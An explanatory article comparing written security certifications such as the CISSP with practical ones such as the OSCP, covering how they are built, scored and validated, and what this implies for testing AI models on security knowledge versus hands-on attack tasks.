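# Written and Practical Examinations in Security Certification, and What They Imply for Testing AI

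## What are the two kinds of examination, and why compare AI tests with them?

A professional certification is a public statement that a person has met an organisation's requirements for a certain kind of work. In cyber security, those requirements usually include a written or practical examination. In a written examination, candidates choose or write answers to questions. The best-known example is the examination for the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). In a practical examination, candidates carry out tasks on working computer systems. Candidates for the OSCP, for instance, must break into machines within a time limit.

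Researchers and companies use the same two formats to test AI in security. They ask a model security questions and count the right answers, or they connect it to a working system and see whether it can carry out an attack. How well scores on the questions predict success at the attacks is a practical question, and people have argued about the human version of it for much longer.

### What a certificate is for

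ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) is the international standard for organisations that certify people. It defines a certificate as an attestation that a person has fulfilled a set of requirements, and competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". An organisation that examines only knowledge and then certifies competence therefore assumes that people who know the material can also use it.

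Certificates exist because the people who need security work done often cannot judge who does it well. A small company hiring its first security specialist has nobody on staff who could interview one properly. Clients have a similar problem when they pay for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into their systems to find and report weaknesses. If the report lists only two minor problems, either the systems are sound or the tester missed something, and the client cannot easily tell which. A certificate from an outside body gives both the company and the client some evidence of competence. Accreditation bodies in turn check the certifiers. ANSI's *Global Trends in the Certification of Persons* explains that the ISO/IEC standard requires a certifier to have evidence that its examinations are fair, valid and reliable.

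A government issues a licence, and a person may not practise without one. A certificate is in principle voluntary, but it can become compulsory. Raymond, who writes on the design of credentialing examinations, gives the example of radiologic technologists in the United States, whose voluntary certification test some states require for a licence. A security certificate becomes compulsory in much the same way when an employer requires it for a job.

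The United States Department of Defense (DoD) has come close to doing this on a large scale. Its *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023) requires service members, civilian employees and contractors in cyber roles to qualify for the role they fill. Each person needs a foundational qualification, which can come from education, training or a certification. Experience can substitute for these within limits. Each person also needs a separate "resident" qualification, which concerns their work in the post itself. A component of the department may require more but may not waive the minimum. DoD's current policy, issued in September 2025, maps commercial certifications to work roles at basic, intermediate and advanced levels.

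Certifying bodies advertise their place on that list. ISC2 (2024), which awards the CISSP, reported that its certifications covered 85% of the 54 approved work roles, more than any other provider's. That figure measures how widely one very large employer accepts the certificates, not how well the people who hold them work. The department itself is more cautious, and under its rules a certificate satisfies only the foundational part of the requirements.

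An examination most directly supports a decision about whether a candidate meets the certifier's minimum standard. The certifier sets a cut score, and everyone who scores at or above it passes. A candidate who barely passes receives the same certificate as one who found the examination easy. An employer with twenty certified applicants for one job often wants to know who will be best at it, but certifiers do not design their examinations to show that.

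### A question and a machine

Most credentialing tests, in any occupation, are written. *Credentialing checklist*, a guide to evaluating such tests, lists observed performance, simulations and work samples as possible forms, but describes objective tests, which have fixed right answers, as the most common.

A flaw called SQL injection shows the difference between written and practical examinations. Suppose the program behind a website's login form pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases, and the database will run it as though the website had sent it.

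In a written examination, candidates might read a description of the form and choose which of four attacks it is vulnerable to: phishing, SQL injection, password guessing or a flood of traffic. A candidate who remembers the definition can answer in perhaps twenty seconds.

In a practical examination, the candidate receives little more than a network address. The machine at that address runs a website with the same flaw, but the candidate is not told about it. The candidate has to find out what services the machine offers, notice that one of several forms behaves oddly when someone types a quotation mark into it, work out which database product the form uses, and write an input that makes the database return a password. The candidate must then think of trying that password somewhere else. The proof of success might be the contents of a file that only an intruder could have read.

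A written question gives the candidate a flaw to name. In a practical examination, most of the work is finding the flaw on the machine, and a candidate who knows every definition in the textbook can still spend three hours at the login form without a useful idea. Written questions can also test more than names, such as what to do first in an incident or which of four repairs would have stopped it. But the right answer is always on the page, and the candidate never has to deal with the consequences of a wrong one.

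Practical examinations are more realistic than written ones but cover less. A written question takes a minute or two, so one paper can cover law, cryptography, network design and staff management. In a practical examination, working on a single machine takes hours, so there is time for only a handful of situations, and a good candidate may be unlucky enough to meet the one technique they have never used.

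### The same two formats for machines

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can write responses to text. The cheapest way to find out what a model knows about security is to give it an AI knowledge test, which is a fixed set of questions, usually multiple-choice, with an answer key.

Some of these tests come directly from certification. For *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected 437 multiple-choice questions associated with certifications from the network companies Cisco and Fortinet and with ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Before each question, they showed the model five sample questions from the same field. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

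Keppler and colleagues compared the models with a human figure of 80%, roughly the usual pass mark for professional certifications such as Cisco's. They call this a "human expert baseline", which is generous, because no human experts were tested on these 437 questions. The 80% is a cut score, which certifiers set to mark minimum competence in people, and Keppler and colleagues themselves describe it as the minimum expected of a certified professional. A model that scores 80% has reached that minimum on questions of this type, but we can't tell from the score whether reaching it means the same thing for a model as for a person.

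The AI counterpart of the practical examination is the hands-on test, in which an AI agent must carry out tasks on working systems. A language model by itself only produces text, so developers make an agent by adding software, called a scaffold, that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the services on a target machine. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, quits, or runs out of time or budget. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security enthusiasts have long played as contests. Players prove that they got into a system by finding a hidden string of characters.

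Keppler and colleagues describe such tests as examining "knowledge, tool use, and planning" in an environment that changes as the agent acts. The score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together, and the same model may do better with better tools or a longer time limit. Human candidates also bring tools, but they choose most of them themselves.

### Reliability, criterion and validity

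Arguments about which format is better tend to run together several things that measurement specialists keep apart. A small invented example will separate them.

A firm hires five penetration testers who scored 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 on a written examination. A year later, their supervisor rates their work from 1 to 5, giving them 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5 in the same order. The rating is the criterion, the outcome the firm hopes the test will predict.

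The validity coefficient is the correlation between the scores and the criterion. We calculate it by multiplying each person's distance from the average score, 70, by their distance from the average rating, 3. The five products are 10, −5, 0, 0 and 20, which add up to 25. If the ratings had risen exactly in line with the scores, the total would have been 50, so the coefficient is 25 divided by 50, or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean no relation, and 1 would mean a perfect one.

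At 0.5 the test is useful and still often wrong about individuals. The highest scorer did the best work, but the tester with 65 outperformed the one with 75, and the one in the middle came last. (Five people are far too few for a real study. One changed rating could move the figure a long way.)

Reliability is how far a candidate's result would stay the same with different questions, tasks, examiners or days. If the five testers sat a second version of the paper a week later and finished in a completely different order, their first scores could hardly predict a supervisor's opinion a year on. In the standard theory of measurement error, the validity coefficient cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.49 can reach 0.7 at most, however good its content. High reliability does not guarantee validity, since a spelling test may give very steady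 results that have no bearing on who can break into a network.

The criterion needs as much scrutiny as the test. A supervisor may favor a tester who writes tidy reports over one who finds serious security holes. Counting the holes each tester finds doesn't easily solve this, because the count also depends on how many the client's systems had. This difficulty is one reason good studies are hard to run in security work.

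The main American reference on these matters is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME). Its opening chapter, *Validity*, defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use. It calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Evidence that a mathematics test is a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course does not justify using the same scores to judge the teachers. Anyone who uses scores in a way that the test's developer did not support has to supply the evidence for that use.

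This rule separates two claims about certification that are easily mistaken for one. A certifier may claim that its examination covers what practitioners need to know. Experts can support that claim by comparing the questions with the work, without tracking how candidates later perform in their jobs. An employer who infers that people who pass will perform better is making a prediction, which needs evidence about a criterion. *Validity* states that anyone who argues from the first claim to the second must support both.

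The same chapter names the two ways a test can fail to measure what it should. Both can occur in written and practical examinations. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out something important, as a written examination does if it is meant to measure the ability to find a flaw that nobody has pointed out. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something irrelevant to what is being tested affects the scores, as when candidates fail a practical examination because they slept badly or their connection to the machines kept dropping.

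### From knowing to doing

When someone passes a knowledge test, what can we conclude about what they can do? Does the same conclusion hold for a machine?

Even without data, it is somewhat plausible that a person who can answer questions about security can also do the practical work. Most people who can answer a hundred questions about attacks on websites have spent time with websites, and picked up knowledge and skill together. A language model can learn the answers from text without ever having operated a system, so the relation between knowledge and skill may not hold for models. It may also be stronger in some respects, if a model can act on what it knows as soon as a scaffold gives it the tools. Evidence is needed to tell which is the case.

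There is little direct evidence from security work. Personnel researchers have spent decades comparing written and practical tests in other occupations, where they call them job knowledge tests and work sample tests, and AI testing is producing its own results. Evidence from one of these areas cannot simply replace evidence from another. A correlation found among mechanics or clerks is a reason to expect a similar one among penetration testers, but a weaker reason to expect one among language models.

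## How does a written examination such as the CISSP work, and what does a pass show?

The CISSP is a general certification for people who design and manage an organisation's security. It dates from 1994 and has more than 190,000 holders in over 170 countries, according to *30 years of change. One credential still leads* (2026), a Help Net Security article that ISC2 sponsored.

Candidates take the examination at a Pearson VUE test centre. They have up to three hours to answer between 100 and 150 questions, in Chinese, English, German, Japanese or Spanish. Besides multiple-choice questions, ISC2 uses formats such as calculations, putting steps in order, clicking on part of a picture, and questions about a scenario or a video. None of these formats has the candidate work on a live system.

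ISC2 divides the content into eight domains, each with a fixed average share of the questions:

| Domain | Weight | Typical matter |
|---|---|---|
| Security and Risk Management | 16% | policy, law, ethics, weighing risks |
| Asset Security | 10% | classifying, storing and destroying data |
| Security Architecture and Engineering | 13% | secure design, cryptography |
| Communication and Network Security | 13% | designing and protecting networks |
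| Identity and Access Management | 13% | who may log in, and what they may do |
| Security Assessment and Testing | 12% | audits, scans, penetration tests |
| Security Operations | 13% | monitoring, incident response, recovery |
| Software Development Security | 10% | security in writing and buying software |

Penetration testing is one topic within a domain that makes up 12% of the examination. The shortest version has 75 scored questions, so about nine come from that domain, and some of those concern audits and other kinds of checking.

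### How ISC2 decides what to ask

ISC2 bases the exam's content on a job task analysis, a study of what security professionals do at work. ISC2 (2024) describes the process, which it usually repeats every three years. A panel of volunteers removes outdated tasks from the current outline and adds new ones. ISC2 then emails the revised list to certificate holders, who rate each task for importance and frequency. A second panel studies the ratings and sets the final outline, including how many questions each domain gets. The current domain weights took effect in April 2024, after the analysis announced in ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023).

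Turning ratings into weights takes judgment. Suppose holders rate "reviewing who can open which files" at 3 out of 5 for importance and 5 for frequency, and "rebuilding after an attacker destroys the company's servers" at 5 for importance and 1 for frequency. If we multiply the two ratings, reviewing file permissions scores 15 and rebuilding scores 5. The examination would then have three times as many questions about permissions as about rebuilding, which few people would want.

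The people making these judgments already hold the certification, because ISC2 requires it of workshop volunteers and sends the survey to holders. They know the work well, but people who do the same work without a CISSP have little say in what the exam covers, so a topic that holders neglect could stay neglected. A new certification has no holders to ask. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 10,000 volunteer professionals contributed to that certification, which is still in development, through job task surveys.

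ISC2 takes at least 15 months to go from job task analysis to published examination. Casey Marks, then ISC2's chief product officer, said in ISC2 (2021) that the examinations should be "cutting edge" but not "bleeding edge", so that every candidate has a fair chance to answer. The CISSP therefore mostly tests established practice. ISC2 can move faster when it needs to. In October 2026, its chief executive told a conference that it was adding AI questions to all its current certifications.

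### Writing and trying out the questions

After the analysis, volunteers spend two or three months matching the tasks to examination content, then four to six months writing and reviewing questions. ISC2 tries out new questions on real candidates by including 25 unscored questions in every CISSP examination. Candidates cannot tell which ones are unscored.

A trial shows how hard a question is and whether it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose 60% of candidates answer a new question correctly. If that is 90% of the strong candidates and 30% of the weak ones, the question separates the two groups well. If it is 60% of both groups, the question only adds noise to the scores, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous.

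In June 2022 ISC2 temporarily doubled the number of trial questions to 50 and lengthened the examination to four hours. ISC2 explained in *Changes to the CISSP Exam Length Coming Soon* (2022) that it wanted a larger and more secure bank of questions. A large bank limits the damage when someone posts remembered questions on a dump site.

ISC2 is seeking 3,000 volunteers to take a pilot examination in December 2026 for the new AI security certification. Marks, now chief operating officer, said the pilot would help show whether the examination measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". The pilot can show how volunteers answer the questions, but not how people who pass go on to perform at work.

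### How experts set the cut score

ISC2 has a panel of experts recommend the passing score, and it tries to include people from different regions and workplaces, with different amounts of experience. A psychometrician, a specialist in measurement, guides the panel as it discusses the minimum competence that a certified person needs and then rates the difficulty of each question. A committee of ISC2 board members makes the final decision on the score.

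This resembles the modified Angoff method, which *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018) describes as the most common method for credentialing examinations. Each expert imagines a minimally qualified candidate, someone who only just deserves the certificate, and estimates the probability that this person would answer a given question correctly. Say three experts give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the first question, an average of 0.8. If the averages for the next three questions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, the imagined candidate should get 2.6 of the four right, or 65%, so the recommended cut score for a hundred similar questions would be 65.

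Small choices in the procedure can change the cut score. Experts who see the answer key may find a question easier than a candidate would, which raises the score. Panels usually discuss their first ratings and revise them, sometimes after seeing how real candidates did. Fabrey and colleagues cite one study in which candidates' results influenced raters about a quarter of the time, though the average change was small.

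Fabrey and colleagues call the choice of cut score a policy decision, because there is usually no outside criterion that could show 65 to be better than 68. One alternative is to give the examination to people already known to be competent or incompetent, and set the cut score where it misclassifies the fewest. Certifiers rarely do this, because they seldom have an independent measure of competence, and obtaining one for enough people is expensive. So the CISSP's cut score represents experts' informed opinion about how much a professional should know.

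ISC2 gives the passing standard as 700 out of 1,000, which is a scaled score rather than a percentage of correct answers. On an examination with a fixed set of questions, the certifier chooses the raw score needed to pass, and that score is converted to 700. If the raw passing score is 65 out of 100 on one version and 62 on a slightly harder one, both become 700.

Accreditation is an outside check on this process. The CISSP was the first security credential that the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organizations that certify people. The board now accredits all nine of ISC2's established certifications. This is good evidence that ISC2 makes and runs its examinations in an orderly way.

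### How adaptive testing works

Since April 2024, all CISSP candidates in all languages have taken an adaptive exam, in which the computer chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers (ISC2, 2025).

ISC2's *Computerized Adaptive Testing* explains the procedure. The first question is well below the passing standard. After each answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks a question the candidate should have about a 50% chance of answering correctly, while keeping to the domain weights. Candidates cannot change earlier answers, because later questions depend on them. NCSBN (2022), the council responsible for the adaptive licensing examination for American nurses, describes the estimate as a dot on a graph with a wide band of uncertainty around it. Each answer moves the dot and narrows the band.

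A standard model of how people answer test questions shows why 50% is a good target. The model below is an illustration and not necessarily the one ISC2 uses. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability P that a candidate answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of the question on the same scale, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people above that difficulty from people below it. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. With a = 1, a candidate one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a candidate one unit below has a 27% chance. With a = 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so each answer says more about the candidate. (The model ignores lucky guesses, which matter in multiple-choice tests, and some certifiers add a third parameter for them.)

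The information that a question provides about a candidate's ability is

a²P(1 − P)

With a = 1, this is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only 0.09 when P is 0.9. We learn little by asking people things they almost certainly know. Adding up the information from all the questions gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in the ability estimate:

standard error = 1/√(total information)

One hundred questions with a = 1 and P = 0.5 give a total information of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. If the candidate instead had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, a hundred questions would give a standard error of 0.33, and reaching 0.2 would take about 278. Adaptive testing spares candidates these extra easy questions.

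If candidates' abilities have a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.2 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.96, so the examination very consistently measures whatever its questions test.

The computer can end the examination after 100 questions, 75 of them scored, if it can place the candidate's ability above or below the passing standard with 95% confidence. In our example, the standard error after 75 scored questions is 0.23, so the estimate has to be about 0.45 from the standard. A candidate whose estimate is 0.4 above it would get more questions and, if the estimate stayed there, would finish after about 96 scored questions, or 121 in all. If the candidate reaches 150 questions or runs out of time without a clear result, the computer compares the latest estimate with the standard. Anyone who runs out of time before answering 100 questions fails.

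Under this system, strong and weak candidates both get roughly half their questions right, but the strong ones pass because their questions are harder. No percentage of correct answers therefore counts as a pass on the CISSP, and a language model that scores 80% on a fixed list of CISSP-style questions hasn't necessarily beaten the human pass mark. To make that comparison, a researcher would need to know how hard the questions were on ISC2's scale.

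### What else the certificate requires

To become a CISSP, a candidate must pass the examination and also have at least five years of relevant paid work in two or more of the eight domains. A degree in a related field or another approved credential can replace at most one of those years. ISC2 counts four weeks of at least 35 hours each as a month of full-time experience, and also accepts part-time work and internships, including unpaid ones. Someone who passes without enough experience can become an Associate of ISC2 and then has six years to gain the experience.

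Candidates must also be endorsed by someone in the industry, commit to ISC2's code of ethics and pay an annual fee (ISC2, *CISSP Experience Waiver Updates*, 2026). To keep the certificate, they need 120 continuing education credits every three years. Angus Macrae, a CISSP holder quoted by Help Net Security, says the point is "not just passing the exam but demonstrating you have the verifiable experience". The quote comes from an advertisement, but the rules support his claim.

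These requirements make up for some of what the written examination leaves out. Five years of paid work show that employers have given the candidate access to real systems and kept paying them, though this doesn't prove that the candidate is good at the work. The endorsement shows that someone in the profession vouches for the candidate. A language model that answers the questions correctly has met none of these requirements.

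The experience requirement may affect the cut score too. Fabrey and colleagues explain that panels often begin with the eligibility rules when they describe the minimally qualified candidate. If the rules require years of work, the panel imagines someone who has learned what people usually learn in that time. It can then set a cut score that makes sense for such a person, even though the questions don't test everything the person has learned. A language model that gets the same score doesn't have that work experience.

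### What a pass supports

Passing the CISSP examination shows broad knowledge of security at a minimum standard. ISC2 says the certification as a whole validates "deep technical and managerial knowledge and experience", but its explanation of the examination refers to a "minimal level of mastery" of the concepts in each domain.

A pass does not guarantee even that minimum in every domain. Strong answers in one domain can make up for weak answers in another, and ISC2 acknowledges that a candidate might pass while "below proficiency" in a domain with a small weight. A CISSP holder could therefore know little about security testing. An employer could not tell this from the result, because candidates who pass receive no numerical score or breakdown by domain.

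The certificate also doesn't show how many attempts someone needed. ISC2 allows up to four in twelve months, with waits of 30, 60 and then 90 days between them. Suppose a candidate slightly below the standard has a 30% chance of passing each time. If the attempts are independent and the candidate learns nothing in between, the chance of passing at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Most people study between attempts, though, so many who pass later have improved.

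ISC2 describes CISSP holders as people who can "design, engineer, and manage" an organisation's security. A security manager may do all of that well without ever attacking a machine, and ISC2 never designed the CISSP to show that someone can break into a system. Practitioners who complain that the CISSP doesn't make anyone a hacker are right, but their complaint applies more to employers who use it to hire penetration testers than to the examination.

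Security+, a certification from CompTIA, is aimed at people earlier in their careers than the CISSP is. CompTIA's *Exam Development* describes a similar process, with an industry survey, expert writers and a psychometrician, and estimates that developing one examination takes 5,000 hours of experts' time. Some of the questions are small simulated exercises, such as putting firewall rules in the right order, which are closer to practical work than multiple-choice questions are. CompTIA recommends work experience but does not require it, so an employer has to rely much more on the examination than with the CISSP.

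The Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH), from EC-Council, covers material much closer to penetration testing than the CISSP does. Its standard examination consists of multiple-choice questions about how attackers find and exploit weaknesses, so a pass is better evidence than a CISSP that someone knows about attacks. It doesn't show that they can carry one out, which EC-Council tests in a separate practical examination.

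## How does a practical examination such as the OSCP work, and what does a pass show?

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) examination is the best-known practical examination in penetration testing. OffSec, a company that sells security training, runs it alongside its PEN-200 course. OffSec requires no work experience or earlier certificate, so it judges candidates only by what they do over the two days of the examination. When ISC2 certifies a CISSP, it can also rely on five years of paid work and an endorsement.

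### The rules

Under OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020), which the company last edited in April 2026, candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines on a private network. They then have another 24 hours to submit a written report. They need 70 points out of 100 to pass.

Three of the machines stand alone and are worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for then taking full control. The other three form a small network that uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers from one place. Two of these are ordinary computers worth 10 points each. The third, worth 20, is the domain controller, the server that controls who can log in to the other two.

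Candidates prove each success with a file hidden on the target machine. They open it from a command line on that machine, take a screenshot that also shows the machine's network address, and enter the file's contents in an online control panel. The panel doesn't show whether the entry is correct.

A proctor watches the candidate's webcam and screen throughout the first day. OffSec introduced proctoring in 2018 in response to concerns about cheating, according to *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025), a series for candidates on the blog of the security company SpecterOps. The examination is open-book, so candidates can use their own notes, the course and the web.

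The rules on tools are stricter. OffSec bans commercial tools, scanners that check for thousands of known flaws at once, and programs that find and exploit flaws automatically. Candidates may use Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made attacks, on only one machine, and they can't switch to another even if the attack fails. OffSec says it wants to test skill in finding and exploiting weaknesses, "not in automating the process".

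OffSec also bans AI chatbots, both during the attack and while writing the report. It introduced the ban soon after ChatGPT appeared, as ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* reported at the time. OffSec compares using a chatbot to getting help from another person, and adds that it reveals examination material to an outsider. Candidates may use a search engine's automatic AI summary. The ban has one exception, the Exploitation Expert examination (OSEE), where candidates may use chatbots freely.

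### An attempt from first scan to report

OffSec emails the connection details at the exact start time. The candidate connects from Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and reads the objectives for each machine. OffSec suggests that candidates start with a light scan for a few common services, such as a website or a file store, and look at those by hand while a slower, fuller scan runs.

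Suppose the scan of one stand-alone machine shows a file store and a website. The file store holds nothing useful. After an hour the candidate notices that the website runs an old program with a publicly known flaw. Somebody has published code that exploits the flaw in a different version, so the candidate has to read the code and adapt it. The adapted code fails twice, then works and gives the candidate a command line with an ordinary user's rights, which earns 10 points.

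For the other 10 points, the candidate has to search the machine again from the inside. An ordinary user can see files and settings that are invisible from the network, and one of them, such as a password that an administrator left in a script, may lead to full control. OffSec warns that candidates often stop looking once they have a way in.

In the Active Directory set, candidates start with an employee's username and password, as if an attacker had already stolen them. They look for a way into the first computer, then the next, and finally the domain controller. If an attack breaks a machine, candidates can reset it to its original state. They have 24 resets and can renew that limit once.

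The report must describe every step, with commands and output, well enough for a competent reader to repeat the attack. OffSec accepts no corrections after submission and emails a pass or fail result within ten business days.

OffSec suggests allowing two to three hours to get into each stand-alone machine, two more hours per machine to gain full control, and four hours for the Active Directory set. The total is 16 to 19 hours, which leaves about five to eight for sleeping, eating and dealing with problems.

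### Which results pass

The points table makes the Active Directory set very important. If candidates take its three machines in order, they can score 0, 10, 20 or 40 on it, and each score leaves a different amount to find elsewhere:

| Active Directory points | Points needed from the stand-alone machines (out of 60) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 |
| 0 | cannot pass |

A candidate who compromises the whole set can pass by getting into all three stand-alone machines without fully controlling any of them, or by fully controlling one and getting into another. A candidate who misses only the domain controller has to do almost everything else.

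On each of the three stand-alone machines, a candidate can fail, gain entry or take full control, which gives 27 combinations. The Active Directory set has four possible scores, so there are 108 possible results. Of these, 22 are passes, and 17 of those include taking the domain controller. The 108 results are not equally likely, but the count shows how much passing depends on that one server.

A single missed step can therefore decide the result. Take a candidate who has the whole Active Directory set, full control of one stand-alone machine and entry to another. That makes 70 points and a pass. If the candidate had overlooked the old program on that last website, the score would be 60 and a fail, with all the other work unchanged. (How far such a result would hold up on a different set of machines is a question of reliability, and six machines are not many.)

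The missed step can also be clerical. A candidate who completes the Active Directory set and two stand-alone machines has 80 points. OffSec gives no points for a machine if the report lacks the required screenshot, so forgetting the screenshot for one stand-alone machine lowers the score to 60.

### Why OffSec changed the examination in 2024

When OffSec (2021) announced the Active Directory set, it also raised the bonus for completing exercises and practice machines to a maximum of 10 points. Full marks on the stand-alone machines plus the full bonus came to exactly 70, the pass mark, so a candidate could pass without attempting Active Directory. OffSec later called this an unintended consequence.

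Candidates also had to begin the set by exploiting a flaw that had nothing to do with Active Directory, and those who couldn't had no way to show what they knew about the rest. Those who could still received no points for the set unless they compromised all three machines. Somebody who compromised two of them and earned 50 points elsewhere would have failed with 50, but would score 70 under the current rules.

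In November 2024 OffSec removed the barrier by giving candidates a username and password at the start. It also introduced partial points for the set and ended bonus points. OffSec said it wanted to assess candidates "more validly and reliably" and to meet the ISO/IEC 17024 standard, and that no other examination recognised under that standard allowed bonus points.

These are good reasons, and they apply to the rest of the examination too. On a stand-alone machine, a candidate who can't get in still can't earn the 10 points for taking full control, however good they are at that step, so those points partly measure skill at getting in.

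OffSec also changed the certificate. Anyone who passes now receives both the OSCP, which lasts for life, and the OSCP+, which expires after three years. According to OffSec's announcement, holders can keep the OSCP+ by passing a recertification examination, passing another qualifying OffSec examination or completing a continuing education programme. An employer who sees only an OSCP can't tell from the title whether its holder passed the old examination or passed the new one and let the OSCP+ expire.

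### What a candidate needs besides technical skill

The SpecterOps author needed three attempts, and the experience shows that many things affect a result. On the first attempt, the author did well on the stand-alone machines but badly on the Active Directory set. The author assumed the problem was a lack of knowledge, so rewrote the relevant notes and practised on more such networks. The author knew more by the second attempt but captured only one file.

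In a later post, the SpecterOps author blamed an undeveloped method for searching machines from the outside, poor notes and bad use of time. The author worked on these and passed the exam on the third attempt. This account shows that a candidate can learn more about the subject and still score lower, though one person's experience can't show how common that is.

Searching is probably the hardest part to learn from a book. Candidates don't know which of a machine's services has the flaw, and until something works, they can't tell whether they're spending their time on the right one. In *OSCP+*, an account of passing in January 2026, t3lesph0re recalls that the answer was usually in something already found and overlooked. Candidates also have to decide when to give up on a machine and move to another, which makes searching hard to separate from managing time.

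The OSCP's demand for stamina is more controversial. Security Café (2023), a blog by penetration testers, partly disagreed with the complaint that the exam tests endurance more than competence. It expected candidates to run out of ideas before they run out of time, and pointed out that client work has tight deadlines too. But fatigue can be the reason a candidate runs out of ideas. Actual engagements also usually give testers several weeks for each phase, according to SpecterOps, so someone who can't think clearly late at night may still do the job well.

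OffSec lists documentation as 33% of the examination, ahead of Active Directory at 26%, even though the report earns no points of its own. This is probably because every other point depends on the report. In a marketing piece, *Beyond OSCP+* (2026), OffSec promises employers that candidates who can't explain what they did, why it mattered and how to fix it don't pass. The examination guide best supports the first part of that promise, because it mainly requires candidates to describe their attacks well enough for a technically competent reader to repeat them, which is different from explaining the findings to a non-technical reader such as a client's finance director.

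A pass shows that a candidate had enough skill, patience, time and screenshots to reach 70 points at least once. A fail is harder to interpret, because the candidate may have lacked only one of these. OffSec gives feedback only to candidates who fail. It doesn't publish its pass rate or the number of certificate holders, so outsiders can't tell how selective the examination is. Despite the certificate's reputation, SpecterOps describes it as entry-level. t3lesph0re writes that a pass "proves you can hack machines in a controlled environment under time pressure", which seems about right.

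### What the examination leaves out

The exam's most obvious omission is that nobody tries to stop the candidate. Companies run software to detect attacks, and many have staff who respond to its alerts. z-r0crypt (2025), who works in red teaming, calls this the biggest gap in the OSCP, because a standard attack tool would get a tester caught at once on a real company network. OffSec teaches evasion in its more advanced OSEP certification. The gap matters less for an ordinary penetration test, which aims to find as many weaknesses as possible, than for red teaming, where testers pursue a particular goal while trying to stay hidden.

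The exam also has no client, and a candidate who crashes a machine can reset it with a button. A tester on a hospital's network can't do that, and consultants often ask permission before running a command that might lock people out of their accounts or take a system down. Before the work starts, somebody has to agree with the client which systems the testers may touch, and breaking that agreement can have legal consequences. Afterwards the testers may have to clean up what they left behind and present their findings. Most of this work happens in teams, whereas OSCP candidates work alone.

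The goal differs too. Security Café points out that OSCP candidates try to get full control, while a client wants to know about all the weaknesses, including minor ones. A candidate who finds one way into a machine gets full marks for entry and has no reason to look for another. A tester who stopped there when working for a client might miss other ways in that an attacker could find.

Candidates also know that OffSec built every machine with a way in, which is a great help fifteen hours into the exam. A tester working for a client has no such assurance and must at some point decide that a system is sound, or at least that more searching isn't worth the client's money, a decision the OSCP machines never require.

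Finally, the network has only three computers. That is enough to show that a candidate can move from one to the next, but a large company may have thousands, including old systems that nobody there fully understands. SpecterOps notes that the course behind the examination leaves out several important parts of Active Directory, such as its system for issuing digital certificates, as well as whole fields such as industrial control systems.

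### Longer tests, divided tests and hybrids

Other certifiers have filled some of these gaps, usually with trade-offs. According to TCM Security's *Practical Network Penetration Tester*, the official page for the PNPT certification, candidates have five days to attack a network and two more to write a report. They begin by gathering public information about the target, and they must get past antivirus software. The exam has no files to capture. To pass, candidates must take over the domain controller, submit a professional report and present it in a live 15-minute session to experienced penetration testers.

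The extra days make stamina matter less and give candidates time to be thorough. hemantha-krishna, who took the PNPT in 2026, finished early, repeated the whole test and found a completely different route to the domain controller. An OSCP candidate would rarely have time for that. But PNPT candidates cannot pass without compromising the domain controller, whereas OSCP candidates who miss it can make up the points elsewhere. In *OSCP vs PNPT*, r3d0t, a blogger who has passed both, found the PNPT closer to a client engagement and the OSCP more formal and pressured, but better known to employers.

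TCM Security uses no proctor and allows every tool, including AI, as long as candidates disclose in the report how they used it. The company's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* justifies this by saying that such tools are now a normal part of the work. Candidates may not use AI as a substitute for their own understanding, but that rule is hard to enforce from a written report alone. The live session should help, because candidates who let a chatbot do the thinking would still have to explain the attack to people who know the subject. An OSCP pass, by contrast, shows what a person can do without a chatbot, which is clearer but perhaps less useful to an employer whose testers all use chatbots.

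CREST, a body that accredits security testing companies and certifies their staff, uses different kinds of test for different skills. In the syllabus for its advanced infrastructure certification, CREST (2022) specifies which skills it assesses by multiple-choice question, written scenario or practical task. The current version of the exam has one hour of multiple-choice questions, two hours of written scenario and three hours of practical work on live systems. In the scenario, candidates write about risks, findings and the scope of an engagement, which covers some of the client work that the OSCP omits. Assessors mark the scenario by hand, and a computer marks the practical.

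Candidates need two thirds of the marks in each of the three parts, so good writing can't make up for weak hacking, or vice versa. The practical has four sections worth 30 marks each and one worth 60. A candidate who scored nothing in the largest section would need full marks in the other four to reach the pass mark of 120 out of 180.

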